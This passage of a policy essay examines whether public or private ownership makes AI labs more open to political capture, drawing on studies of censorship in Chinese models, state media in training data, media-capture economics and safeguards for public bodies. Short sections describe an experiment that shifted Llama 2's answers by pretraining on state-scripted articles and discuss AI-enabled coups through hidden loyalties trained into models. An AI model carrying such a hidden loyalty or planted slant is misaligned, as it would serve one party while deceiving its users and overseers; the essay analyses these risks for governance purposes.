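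A model that rarely refuses can still censor its answers by repeating the government's account. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1 with 646 sensitive prompts and found few outright refusals but substantial evidence of omission and reframing.

The nearest thing to a comparison between a Chinese state lab and a company is *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that can describe pictures. The researchers tested seven Chinese models and two others on 200 photographs on politically sensitive topics, altered copies of 14 well-known images, and the names of 52 people and events. Every model answered in Chinese and English three times, producing 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each checked all of them for refusals and for "state-aligned framing", meaning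 answers that advanced the official narrative. For example, one Alibaba model described tanks in Beijing in June 1989 as a "military parade" with a sense of "national pride".

One of the seven, InternVL3-8B from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is built on the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba used the same family of language models for its own Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released within about three months of InternVL3-8B. The two systems therefore share much of their pretraining, but different organisations did the later training. Comparing them is about as close as the published evidence comes to isolating the effect of ownership.

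The Shanghai state lab's model refused 11.1% of prompts and Alibaba's refused 5.4%, but refusals varied more across four generations of Alibaba's own models, from 9.0% in the oldest to 2.0% in the third. State-aligned framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0% across those generations. The Shanghai lab's model used such framing less often than Alibaba's two newest models, though on Chinese prompts it did so more often than both non-Chinese models. Among the Chinese models, state-aligned framing varied more by generation than by owner.

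These rates are uncertain and probably too low. They are based on Claude's labels, and in a sample checked by three human experts, Claude missed more than half of the answers that at least two of them identified as having state-aligned framing. The experts also often disagreed about which answers qualified.

The state lab's model and the companies' models both repeated official narratives, which is weak evidence that national law matters more than ownership. The Shanghai lab's model may have inherited some of its tendencies from Alibaba's, so the similarity may not show that two independent developers responded to the law in the same way. None of these studies tested a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed lab, which might have provided a second comparison.

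Russia also allows a comparison between a state-owned and a private developer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in the six UN languages. They looked for refusals and for answers that left out or played down important facts. When asked in Russian, GigaChat, made by the majority state-owned bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, made by the private company Yandex, both refused very often. Sberbank earns its money from customers, so it is a company with a state shareholder rather than a public lab. Still, the result fits the Chinese evidence that private developers under an authoritarian government censor too.

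### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

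Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Meta's Llama 2 additional pretraining on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on similar subjects had a smaller effect, so the change did not come only from exposure to the Chinese language.

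The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English, with both answers translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. The researchers also tested versions of ChatGPT and Claude on 37 countries with relatively distinctive national languages. The more tightly a government controlled its country's media, the more favourable to it the answers in the local language tended to be, compared with those in English. AI judges scored these answers, and the result is only a correlation.

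OpenAI had no obvious reason to make GPT-3.5 more favorable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. They ran the original tests in 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a member of the team, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. A public lab in a democracy would have the same problem if it trained on the same web text. Public funding might pay for more careful filtering, but public ownership alone would not remove state media text from the training data.

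### Political leanings in American models

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models American political questions based on research at Dartmouth and Stanford (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models were those behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. The Post asked the questions in English, gave the models no information about the user, limited each answer to 30 words, and classified the arguments as left-leaning, right-leaning or both.

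According to AInauten's summary of the article, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases, and that even Grok and Arya leaned left more often than not. According to Frazier and Reddie (2026) in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only leading model besides Gemini to give neutral answers most of the time.

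All six models came from private companies, so the test provides no direct evidence about public labs. It does show how much private companies can differ from one another. The 30-word limit may have exaggerated the leanings, since a model that would normally explain two positions might have room for only one.

Anthropic's test of matching requests from the left and the right produced a different ranking from the Post's test. Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and GPT-5 scored 89%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Anthropic's test used older model versions, and the two tests measure different things. A model could write equally good speeches for both parties and still give a left-leaning answer to a neutral question about taxes.

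Measuring a political lean also doesn't show that anyone imposed it. Arya's developers market it as conservative and Musk has complained about Grok's politics, so presumably neither owner wanted a model that leaned left. The lean could have come from the web text, the people who rated answers, or older models whose answers the developers reused. The Post ran its test almost a year after President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only neutral models, and most of the models it tested still leaned left. This is some evidence that neither an owner's wishes nor a government's purchasing rules easily change a model's overall leaning, although either might change its answers on a few chosen subjects.

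### Why ownership is hard to isolate

Comparing today's public models with ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the models differ in several other ways. The public models are usually smaller and weaker, and many concentrate on languages that companies neglect. A small model may give a one-sided answer because it lacks information about the other side. Release dates matter too, as the changes between generations of Alibaba's models show.

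Public labs also use companies' models. The Swiss team used an Alibaba model to judge Apertus's answers on controversial questions, so a similarity between Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen could come from that judging. Ko (2026) notes in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to distilled models, which DeepSeek or other developers trained to imitate R1's answers. A public lab that used R1 this way could reproduce Chinese restrictions without any pressure from Beijing.

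The same model can give different answers depending on who runs it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed significantly from those of a mostly Western comparison group, but those from a version hosted by Amazon did not. A researcher who tested a company's model through the company's website and a public lab's model from downloaded files might therefore mistake the effect of the website's filter for an effect of ownership.

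A fairer test would start with one base model and compare versions that public labs and companies in the same country had post-trained. Researchers would run every version on their own computers, ask the same questions in the same languages, and have independent raters score the answers. They would need several labs of each kind. Yang and colleagues compared two non-Chinese models with seven Chinese ones. There are only 36 ways to choose which two of the nine models are labelled non-Chinese, so a two-sided test treating each model as one observation could not have produced a p-value below 0.056, even if both non-Chinese models had scored lower than all the others. Few public labs build their own models, so a study of ownership would face much the same limit however many questions researchers asked.

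## Is one public lab easier to capture than several companies?

There are too few public AI labs to measure how ownership affects a model's values. News media have a longer record, because most countries have had both state-owned and private outlets, and governments have always had reasons to influence them. Economists use the term "media capture" for cases where a government gets outlets to withhold damaging news without formally censoring them. Their research suggests that a lab's independence may depend on how many rivals it has as well as on who owns it.

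### The price of silence

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) model media capture. In their model, news outlets find proof that the politician in office is bad. The politician can offer each outlet a reward for suppressing it, such as cash or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. If even one outlet publishes, voters find out, so the politician silences either all of them or none.

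Suppose the story is worth *a* in sales and advertising. If five outlets published it, each would earn *a*/5. But an outlet that knows the other four will stay silent could earn the whole of *a* by publishing alone, so the politician must offer each of the five at least *a*, rather than *a*/5, to stay silent.

Favours also cost the politician more than they are worth to the outlet, because laws against bribery force them into roundabout forms. If it costs *t* to deliver a favour worth 1, capture pays when

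n × t × a < r

where *n* is the number of outlets and *r* is what silence is worth to the politician. Let *a* be 10 and *r* be 100. With five outlets and a *t* of 3, silence costs 150, so the outlets stay free. With one outlet it costs 30, and the politician buys it.

State ownership lowers *t*. A minister who wants to reward a private newspaper has to find a favour that a prosecutor won't notice, whereas a state outlet already gets its budget and its senior managers from the government. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the cheapest to influence, unless their governance makes them truly independent, as they think the BBC's may. They expect private companies with many small shareholders to be the most expensive. With the same *a* and *r*, and invented values of *t*, the costs are:

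| Who owns the outlets | t | Cost of silencing all of them | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five private companies | 3 | 150 | No |
| One private company | 3 | 30 | Yes |
| Five state-owned outlets | 1 | 50 | Yes |
| One state-owned outlet | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| One well-protected public body | 12 | 120 | No |
| Five private companies and one state-owned outlet | 3 and 1 | 160 | No |

Adding a state-owned outlet to the five companies slightly raises the cost of capture, while replacing the companies with that outlet cuts the cost to 10. A single public body can still stay free, but its legal protections must then prevent capture without help from competitors.

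Peru in the 1990s fits the model well. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept careful records of his bribes. Besley and Prat cite an analysis of these records that found he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He did not pay Canal N, a small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Fujimori lost office that November.

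The number of outlets depends on what it costs to start one. Suppose each outlet has an even chance of finding the story, making it worth 5 on average. If starting an outlet costs 1, five can cover their costs. At a *t* of 3, the politician can afford to silence only three, so the market stays free. If starting an outlet costs 2, only two can cover their costs by reporting honestly. The politician can afford to silence both, and a third will open just to be paid off. Training a frontier model costs far more than starting a newspaper, so by this reasoning AI should be easier to capture than the press, whoever owns the labs.

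### Evidence from newspapers and television

Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2003), in *Who Owns the Media?*, traced the owners of the five largest newspapers and five largest television stations in each of 97 countries at the end of 1999. On average, the state controlled 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations. After controlling for income, school enrolment, autocracy and state ownership in the rest of the economy, they found that a fully state-owned press was associated with a lower political rights score than a fully private one, by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error 0.06). It was also associated with more journalists in jail, on one of two measures. The results for television were weaker and often not statistically significant.

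Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't establish that state ownership caused the harm, because a government that wants to restrict its citizens' rights may also take over newspapers. The study also puts the BBC in the same category as a Myanmar television station that the army controlled directly, so we can learn little from its averages about arm's-length bodies like the BBC.

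Besley and Prat used much the same ownership data for 88 countries. Where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five papers had more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere. Both gaps are in the direction the model predicts, but this is hardly an independent test, and the averages don't adjust for how democratic each country was.

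Djankov and colleagues also found worse outcomes where the state owned both newspapers and television than where it owned only one, which is more relevant to the choice between adding a public lab and replacing companies with one. In Western Europe, the state controlled almost half of the leading television stations and none of the leading newspapers. Djankov and colleagues suggest that private newspapers keep state television in check, which might explain why the results for television were weaker. Democracies may simply be more likely to choose mixed ownership, but Western Europe shows that large public broadcasters can coexist with a free press.

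Private ownership does not guarantee independence. According to Djankov and colleagues, election monitors in Ukraine around that time found that the state channel gave the incumbent president 51% of its election coverage, and that three quarters of this coverage was positive. The figures were almost the same (48.5% and 73%) for Inter, a private channel about a third owned by a deputy speaker of parliament. STB, a private channel without such ties, gave the incumbent 23% of its coverage, of which 40% was positive.

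The number of outlets can also mislead if the same person controls several of them. For ten years between 1994 and 2011, Silvio Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national channels (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015). He owned three and influenced the others as prime minister. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) found that news on public television moved to the right after his coalition replaced the centre-left in 2001. Some left-leaning viewers switched from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled, but this offset only part of the shift.

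Italy later switched to digital television, which gave viewers many more free channels. Barone and colleagues compared areas that switched at different times and estimated that the switch cut the vote for Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that extra outlets reduce the influence of a captured one, because the timing depended on a technical schedule unrelated to how each town voted.

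The best US evidence on private owners comes from Sinclair, which owns nearly 200 local television stations. In September 2017 it bought 14 more, ten of which produced their own news. Researchers compared transcripts from these stations and rival stations in the same cities, before and after the purchase. Under Sinclair, the share of airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the usual level, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right, by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations.

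Viewers had not asked for Sinclair's changes to the news. Ratings at the stations it had just bought fell slightly, if at all, and its older stations had smaller audiences than their local rivals. Sinclair could save money by sending the same political segments to every station, and those savings may have outweighed the loss of a few viewers. A single purchase changed the news in several cities at once, with no government involved.

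Hungary is an example of a government paying private owners. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, found large favours in both directions. The government gave friendly outlets advertising, and those outlets covered corruption more gently. An earlier version of the study reports that state-owned firms tilted their advertising heavily towards connected newspapers under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones. The study compared them with private firms, which would also have favoured those newspapers if they had simply been good places to advertise. The main connected newspaper covered corruption less than an opposition paper did, but the gap disappeared after its owner publicly broke with the government.

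Szeidl and Szucs estimated that the owner's ideology and the exchange of favours were both important, so a government may not need to do favours for an owner who already agrees with it. Capture also has limits. In 2026 the opposition party Tisza won a landslide after 16 years of pro-government broadcasting. Media Finance Monitor attributes the result to economic mismanagement and corruption, among other things. Friendly coverage may have delayed the government's defeat, but Hungarians could judge prices and public services for themselves.

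### Where AI models differ from news

In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet that refuses to stay silent wins readers because they can see it has a story the others lack. A lab that refuses to slant its model has no such visible advantage. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tariff raised prices sees one answer and can't tell what a more independent model would have written. Customers won't pay for independence they can't recognise, so *a* is small. In the example with five private companies, the government can afford to capture all of them once *a* falls below about 6.7. Published tests of models' political answers can make capture more expensive by showing customers which models to avoid.

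A public lab that has never had a public dispute with its minister may be either very independent or very obedient. Besley and Prat show that countries without political scandals similarly have either very independent media or very obedient ones.

Having several labs limits how many people a slant in one model can reach, but it may not make a slant at any one lab less likely. A story kept out of four newspapers still becomes public if a fifth prints it. But most people who ask a chatbot a question don't ask four others, so a slant in one popular model reaches that model's users whatever its rivals do. For example, whoever slipped a political instruction into Grok's system prompt didn't have to change ChatGPT to reach Grok's users.

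Competition can even help officials who want a model to do something for them rather than keep quiet, because they need only one capable supplier to accept their terms, as the Pentagon found with OpenAI. If five companies each have an 80% chance of refusing a demand and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% for a single company. In practice, a company that expects a rival to accept has even less reason to refuse. A government-run lab might have no choice, since a minister could order it to comply.

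Separate labs also don't make fully independent decisions. Developers draw on much of the same web text, so the Chinese state articles that Waight and colleagues found in a public collection could affect many models at once. Developers also depend on a few suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the US government's temporary restriction in June 2026 on Fable 5, an Anthropic model. According to public reports, Amazon's cloud business had warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The article suggests that the few large cloud companies may come to act as regulators of frontier AI. An official could then pressure one cloud company instead of each lab that rents its computers.

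AI companies also want more from governments than newspapers do. The Cairo Review lists chips, electricity, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. Each gives officials a legal way to reward a company, which makes *t* lower than it would be for a firm that only sold news. Officials can also threaten to withhold them, and they lose little by making the threat if the company gives in.

Buying the silence of news outlets gets more expensive with each additional outlet, but a procurement rule takes about as much work to write for fifty suppliers as for five. Such a rule, like Trump's order on ideological neutrality, affects many more companies than a private favour does, but companies can read it and object.

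AI is harder to capture than news because a government can't alter a model that people have already downloaded and has little power over developers abroad. The Cairo Review argues that American interventions make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who worry about Washington's discretion. Chinese models carry Beijing's restrictions, so an American who switches to one may only exchange one government's influence for another's. Still, someone who asked an American model and a Chinese model the same question would have a better chance of noticing both governments' influence.

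### The case against a single AI project

In June 2026, during the debate over public stakes in AI companies, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned against "Central Government AI". Thierer argued similarly that month in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that people discover which ideas work through competition among firms, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support.

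Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. In it, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thought a merger would concentrate power, because a single project would have no rivals to limit what it charged, whom it served or what it did with its most capable systems. The effects on the race with China and on protecting the models from theft could be good or bad. They preferred to look for safeguards that would help with one project or several, rather than press for a merger.

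*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the worst case. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might not need them. The group could openly build systems that obey only its leaders, train a hidden loyalty into systems that others use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for itself. A hidden loyalty would be an extreme form of value capture, since the model would serve one person while appearing to serve everyone.

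Having several labs would help against some of this. Researchers could use one developer's model to examine another's, and a group with exclusive access to one system would face opponents with comparable systems. The same report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that one compromised developer couldn't corrupt all of it. But a company's chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model as easily as a president could, and more developers means more people in a position to try. This is a reason to have several well-supervised labs rather than one, but not a reason to prefer private labs to public ones.

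There is a reasonable case for a single project. A legislature might find it easier to supervise one lab than five, and a lab without competitors could spend longer on testing. Competition can also distort what people read. Besley and Prat mention other models of the media in which more outlets produce more bias, because readers like to see their beliefs confirmed or because reporters have opinions of their own. Companies competing for users are similarly tempted to tell them what they like to hear, as OpenAI's flattering update showed.

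The case against a single project is stronger the more independent the companies would otherwise be. According to an article in the Cairo Review, the "soft nationalization" of American AI is already under way. The article expects the government first to learn about new models, then to approve some uses, and then to build the models into classified work, while the labs stay in private hands. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give officials access to new models before release, and some executives reportedly believe that the government now expects them to do so. China has gone further, and the article argues that it has little need to seize its labs because it can already steer them.

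A formal takeover would still remove at least one protection that steering leaves in place, the freedom of staff to quit and work for a rival. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers might fall behind despite privileged access to computers. If no other lab existed, researchers who objected to a change in the model's values could resign but couldn't build a better model elsewhere.

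### Adding a lab or replacing companies

The main reply to these warnings is that frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies, and that an owner can change a company's product without bribing anyone. Sinclair, for example, could change the news at its stations by supplying different segments. Five companies whose owners share a political outlook or depend on the same government contracts provide less protection than five independent ones would.

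A public lab working alongside the companies would add a developer with different incentives. If it carried no advertising, for example, its model's recommendations could help to expose a commercial slant in the companies' models. Their models could help to expose a slant in favour of the government. These checks depend on the lab and the companies having different reasons to mislead people, so they could work even if the lab were no more virtuous. As with a lab that has several funders, the protection would be weakest where their interests coincide.

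The benefit would disappear if the public lab drove enough companies out of business. In the example of five private companies and one state-owned outlet, silencing all six costs 160. If the subsidised outlet took so many customers that three of the companies closed, the cost would fall to 70 and capture would be worthwhile. A government that ran a lab would also regulate the lab's competitors and buy from them, so it could drive them out unintentionally, for instance by requiring every agency to use the public model.

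Senator Sanders and the Trump administration have both considered government stakes in the existing companies. These would leave the number of companies unchanged but give the government a new way to influence each one. If that halved *t* from 3 to 1.5, silencing all five would cost 75 instead of 150. By this measure, five companies in which the state held influential shares could be easier to capture than five independent ones with a public competitor. Kalash's proposal to cap or suspend the state's votes would remove much of that influence.

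A public competitor would also have to be good enough for people to use in place of the companies' models. In another version of Besley and Prat's model, outlets differ in how well they investigate, and the government pays only those that can find the story. A weak outlet therefore adds to the number of outlets without adding to the cost of suppressing a story it would have missed. Similarly, Apertus gives people who distrust ChatGPT an alternative, but few will choose it for difficult work while it remains years behind. A public lab near the frontier would be a much stronger check on the companies, but it would need far more public money and be a more tempting target for the politicians who approved its budget.

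## Which institutional rules have protected public bodies from political pressure?

Politicians who approve a lab's budget can threaten the lab most easily when its funding comes up for renewal. To weaken that kind of threat, some countries have promised public bodies money years ahead. Others have made the people in charge hard to dismiss, or divided control among several governments. Politicians have since tested most of these safeguards, some of which have failed.

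### Money promised in advance

The BBC gets most of its income from the licence fee, a charge on households that watch live television or use its streaming service. A royal charter lasting about ten years sets out the BBC's purposes and governance. Ministers who want to put financial pressure on the BBC therefore have to wait for a fee settlement or a new charter.

The UK government has used licence fee negotiations to put financial pressure on the BBC. In October 2010 it froze the fee for six years after what IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, describes as three days of private negotiations. The BBC also took on the cost of the World Service, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and rural broadband. Digital TV Europe's *BBC sees licence fee frozen as harsh times loom* put the real-terms cut at about 16% and reported that the BBC had accepted it to avoid paying for free licences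 for people over 75, which would have cost about £556 million.

Five years later, a new government passed that cost to the BBC anyway. According to Enders Analysis' *BBC to pay for the over-75s* (2015), the talks took less than a week and brought the BBC some financial benefits in return, but the approaching charter renewal made it very difficult for the BBC to protest. In *Arrangements for over-75s TV licence concession from 2017/18* (2015), the ministers Osborne and Whittingdale thanked the BBC for having "once again agreed to contribute to reductions in spending". An opposition peer quoted in Hansard's *Concessionary Television Licences* (2015) called the agreement "another back-room deal".

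Neither deal specified what the BBC should broadcast. In 2010 the government was also cutting the culture department's budget by 25%, so the freeze isn't evidence that ministers were punishing journalists. But a broadcaster that can lose a sixth of its income in three days has a reason not to annoy ministers before a settlement. VLV (2026), a viewers' group, says this vulnerability produces "institutional caution", which is plausible but hard to measure.

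The BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027. The prime minister said on 30 November that the government hadn't decided how to change the licence fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). The BBC wants a charter with no fixed end date. VLV wants an independent commission to propose the fee after a public consultation, and King's College London has suggested a fixed cycle like the one for the railways. All three proposals would leave less room for a hurried private deal. According to UK Parliament, Parliament's only formal roles at present are to debate the charter agreement and to pass, usually without debate, the regulations that put a settlement into effect.

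American public broadcasting had weaker protection from the start. In 1967 a commission set up by the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, recommended funding it through a tax on television sets so that the money wouldn't depend on an annual vote, but Congress chose annual votes. From 1975 Congress approved the money two years ahead, although President Ford had proposed five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025). The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit whose directors the president appointed with the Senate's consent, passed the money on to local stations.

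This arrangement collapsed within four months in 2025. In April the White House moved to dismiss three of the CPB's five sitting directors. In May the president issued an executive order telling the CPB to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the television network PBS, which he considered biased. While the CPB was fighting in court, Congress cancelled all the funding it had already approved for the CPB's next two years, nearly $1.1 billion. The votes were 51–48 in the Senate and 216–213 in the House, according to Fortune (2025). The CPB began closing down in August, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

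Ford's five years of funding would have failed in the same way, because a majority that can cancel two years of funding can cancel five. The tax might have done slightly better, because a tax continues until Congress repeals it, whereas an appropriation runs out unless Congress renews it. But no Congress can stop a later one from repealing a tax or cancelling funding.

Local stations survived better than the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), the body created to protect them. In the 2024 financial year, the CPB's main grants supplied about 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6.0% of public radio's, though rural stations often relied on them much more. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026) reports that some of the nearly 1,500 stations have cut staff or plan to close, but that PBS and NPR are still operating. Most stations also had support from donors,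 universities or state governments. A frontier AI lab would find it hard to replace government funding this way, because few donors could pay for the enormous amount of computing power it needs.

Congress defunded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) openly, and a later Congress can reverse the decision, so this wasn't value capture. Critics who considered its news slanted had long argued that taxpayers shouldn't pay for it, and they won a vote in Congress. But managers of a public AI lab would remember that vote whenever their model gave an answer that a majority in Congress disliked.

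### Protection from dismissal

Governments often protect central bankers from dismissal because a politician facing an election may want low interest rates, even if they cause inflation later. A law granting this protection doesn't always work. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence and compared the scores with inflation. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation tended to be higher where central bank governors changed more often.

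Argentina had 0.93 changes of central bank governor a year over the decades studied, so a governor lasted about 13 months on average. The legal term was four years, but by custom governors offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, the last of them in March 2021, two days after a sharp rise in interest rates. The correlation between turnover and inflation doesn't prove that dismissals caused inflation, because high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. It does suggest that how long a lab's directors have lasted would be more informative about its independence than its statute.

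The United States has now ruled out much of the protection that comes from limiting when officials can be dismissed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress can't restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

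On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while she challenges her dismissal. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority saw the Federal Reserve as continuing a tradition of independence from the president that began with the first national banks. An AI lab would have no such history to cite.

*Slaughter* concerns officials with executive power, such as the power to make binding rules, decide cases against private parties or sue on the government's behalf. The Court pointed out that Congress also chartered Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, and that an office doesn't necessarily come with executive power. A publicly funded lab that only trained and released a model might therefore be allowed directors protected from removal. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the Chemical Safety Board,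 which only investigates accidents and makes recommendations, among the agencies whose protection is now at risk.

A lab that also licensed other developers' models would have a much weaker case for protection from dismissal by the president, so Congress would have a good reason to give licensing to another body. Senator Sanders's proposed commission, which would vote the government's shares in AI companies, might also count as executive. If so, the president could dismiss its members at will, even though they would be chosen from a bipartisan list.

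Congress can still regulate how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions rules on minimum attendance and supermajority votes. Suppose a lab has five directors, no more than three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to change its model's specification. If the president dismissed the other two, the remaining three couldn't change the specification until the Senate confirmed replacements, but they couldn't correct a mistake in it either. The CPB alleged that the White House dismissed its directors to leave the board too small to do business.

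Rules on dismissal also don't stop a government from appointing directors who already agree with it. Ministers choose the BBC's chair and four other members of its 14-person board. Richard Sharp, who became chair in 2021, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not disclosed his role in efforts to arrange a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who chose him. In the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the board.

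### Control shared among governments

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has about 25 member states. Each has one vote on the governing council, although contributions depend on national income and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. The council appoints the director-general and approves the budget. CERN's founding convention of 1953 forbids staff to take instructions from any government and obliges member states to respect this.

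CERN's member states have mostly pressured it over money. In the mid-1980s Britain considered leaving because of the cost. CERN's council commissioned an outside review of the lab's management, and Britain stayed. In 1996 Germany pushed for savings and the other members agreed to a smaller budget, just as CERN was preparing to build its largest accelerator. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save about €20 million a year, but scientists protested and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

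A large contributor can therefore reduce CERN's costs, but none is known to have changed its findings. This is weak evidence of protection, because findings in particle physics have little effect on elections. CERN's rules protect it much better from one government than from all its members acting together. When the members have agreed on a political matter, they have used CERN to pursue it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for example, the council voted to end cooperation with Russia, and the agreement lapsed in November 2024.

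The European Research Council funds individual scientists with European Union money, about €16 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its Scientific Council of 22 researchers sets the strategy and chooses the reviewers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints those researchers on the advice of an independent committee, and a Commission agency administers the grants.

In early 2020 Mauro Ferrari, the new president of the European Research Council (ERC), wanted a special programme on Covid-19 and proposed it to the European Commission's president. The ERC's Scientific Council refused because the ERC exists to fund ideas that scientists propose themselves. In March the council's members unanimously asked Ferrari to resign, and he left in April. He blamed the ERC's rigidity, while the members accused him of neglecting the job and said the ERC was already funding relevant research. The ERC's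 rules stopped a well-connected official with a popular cause from redirecting its money, though anyone who thinks Ferrari was right about the programme will see this as a drawback of independence.

Scientists chose who won European Research Council grants, but the council's Scientific Council couldn't protect the winners from a dispute between governments. In 2022, grant winners at British universities had to move to an eligible country or lose their grants, because the EU was delaying Britain's membership of its research programme during an argument over Northern Ireland.

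An AI lab sponsored by several governments could borrow both designs, putting scientists in charge of the specification and a council of states in charge of the budget. No single minister could then order the lab to make its model give a flattering account of one country's economy. The states might still agree to stop the model from discussing something that embarrassed them all, such as a joint surveillance programme.

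### Panels drawn by lot

Frazier and Reddie want ordinary citizens to help decide which models the government uses. Under their proposal, committees of experts and members of the public would write realistic scenarios for one area of government, such as immigration cases, and keep them secret until the test. A panel of citizens would study the facts and competing arguments, then decide and explain why. The models would receive the same material. Models whose decisions and reasoning came closest to the panel's would have an advantage when agencies bought AI.

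The panel would be hard to rig because, as Frazier and Reddie put it, "no one can pack a lottery". If 40% of the population supports the governing party, the chance that its supporters form a majority on a randomly drawn panel of 100 is about 2%. On a panel of 12 it is about 16%, so a larger panel gives more protection. But many people decline to serve, and organisers have to balance the panel by age, region and other characteristics, which gives them some discretion over who is chosen.

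Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that their score rewards agreement with the public even when the public is wrong, and that developers would start training models to raise it. The public has no single view on abortion or guns, so on those topics Frazier and Reddie would instead check whether a model presents each side fairly. They also acknowledge that on technical subjects such as bank regulation, panellists would tend to follow the most persuasive expert.

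That last problem gives the people who write the scenarios and assemble the evidence more power than the panel. Frazier and Reddie would put them under a commission whose members serve staggered six-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause, with a limit on how many come from one party. Their model is the US Sentencing Commission, which belongs to the judicial branch, but their commission would be part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration renamed and redirected without needing a new law. After *Slaughter*, which came 11 days before their essay, the members' protection from dismissal might survive if the commission only published scores, but it would be more doubtful if those scores determined who won contracts.

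Governments can also ignore a panel. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many. Ireland's citizens' assembly had more effect when it recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, because a referendum followed in 2018 and voters agreed. A panel on AI values would need a guarantee that officials will act on its verdict or explain publicly why they won't.

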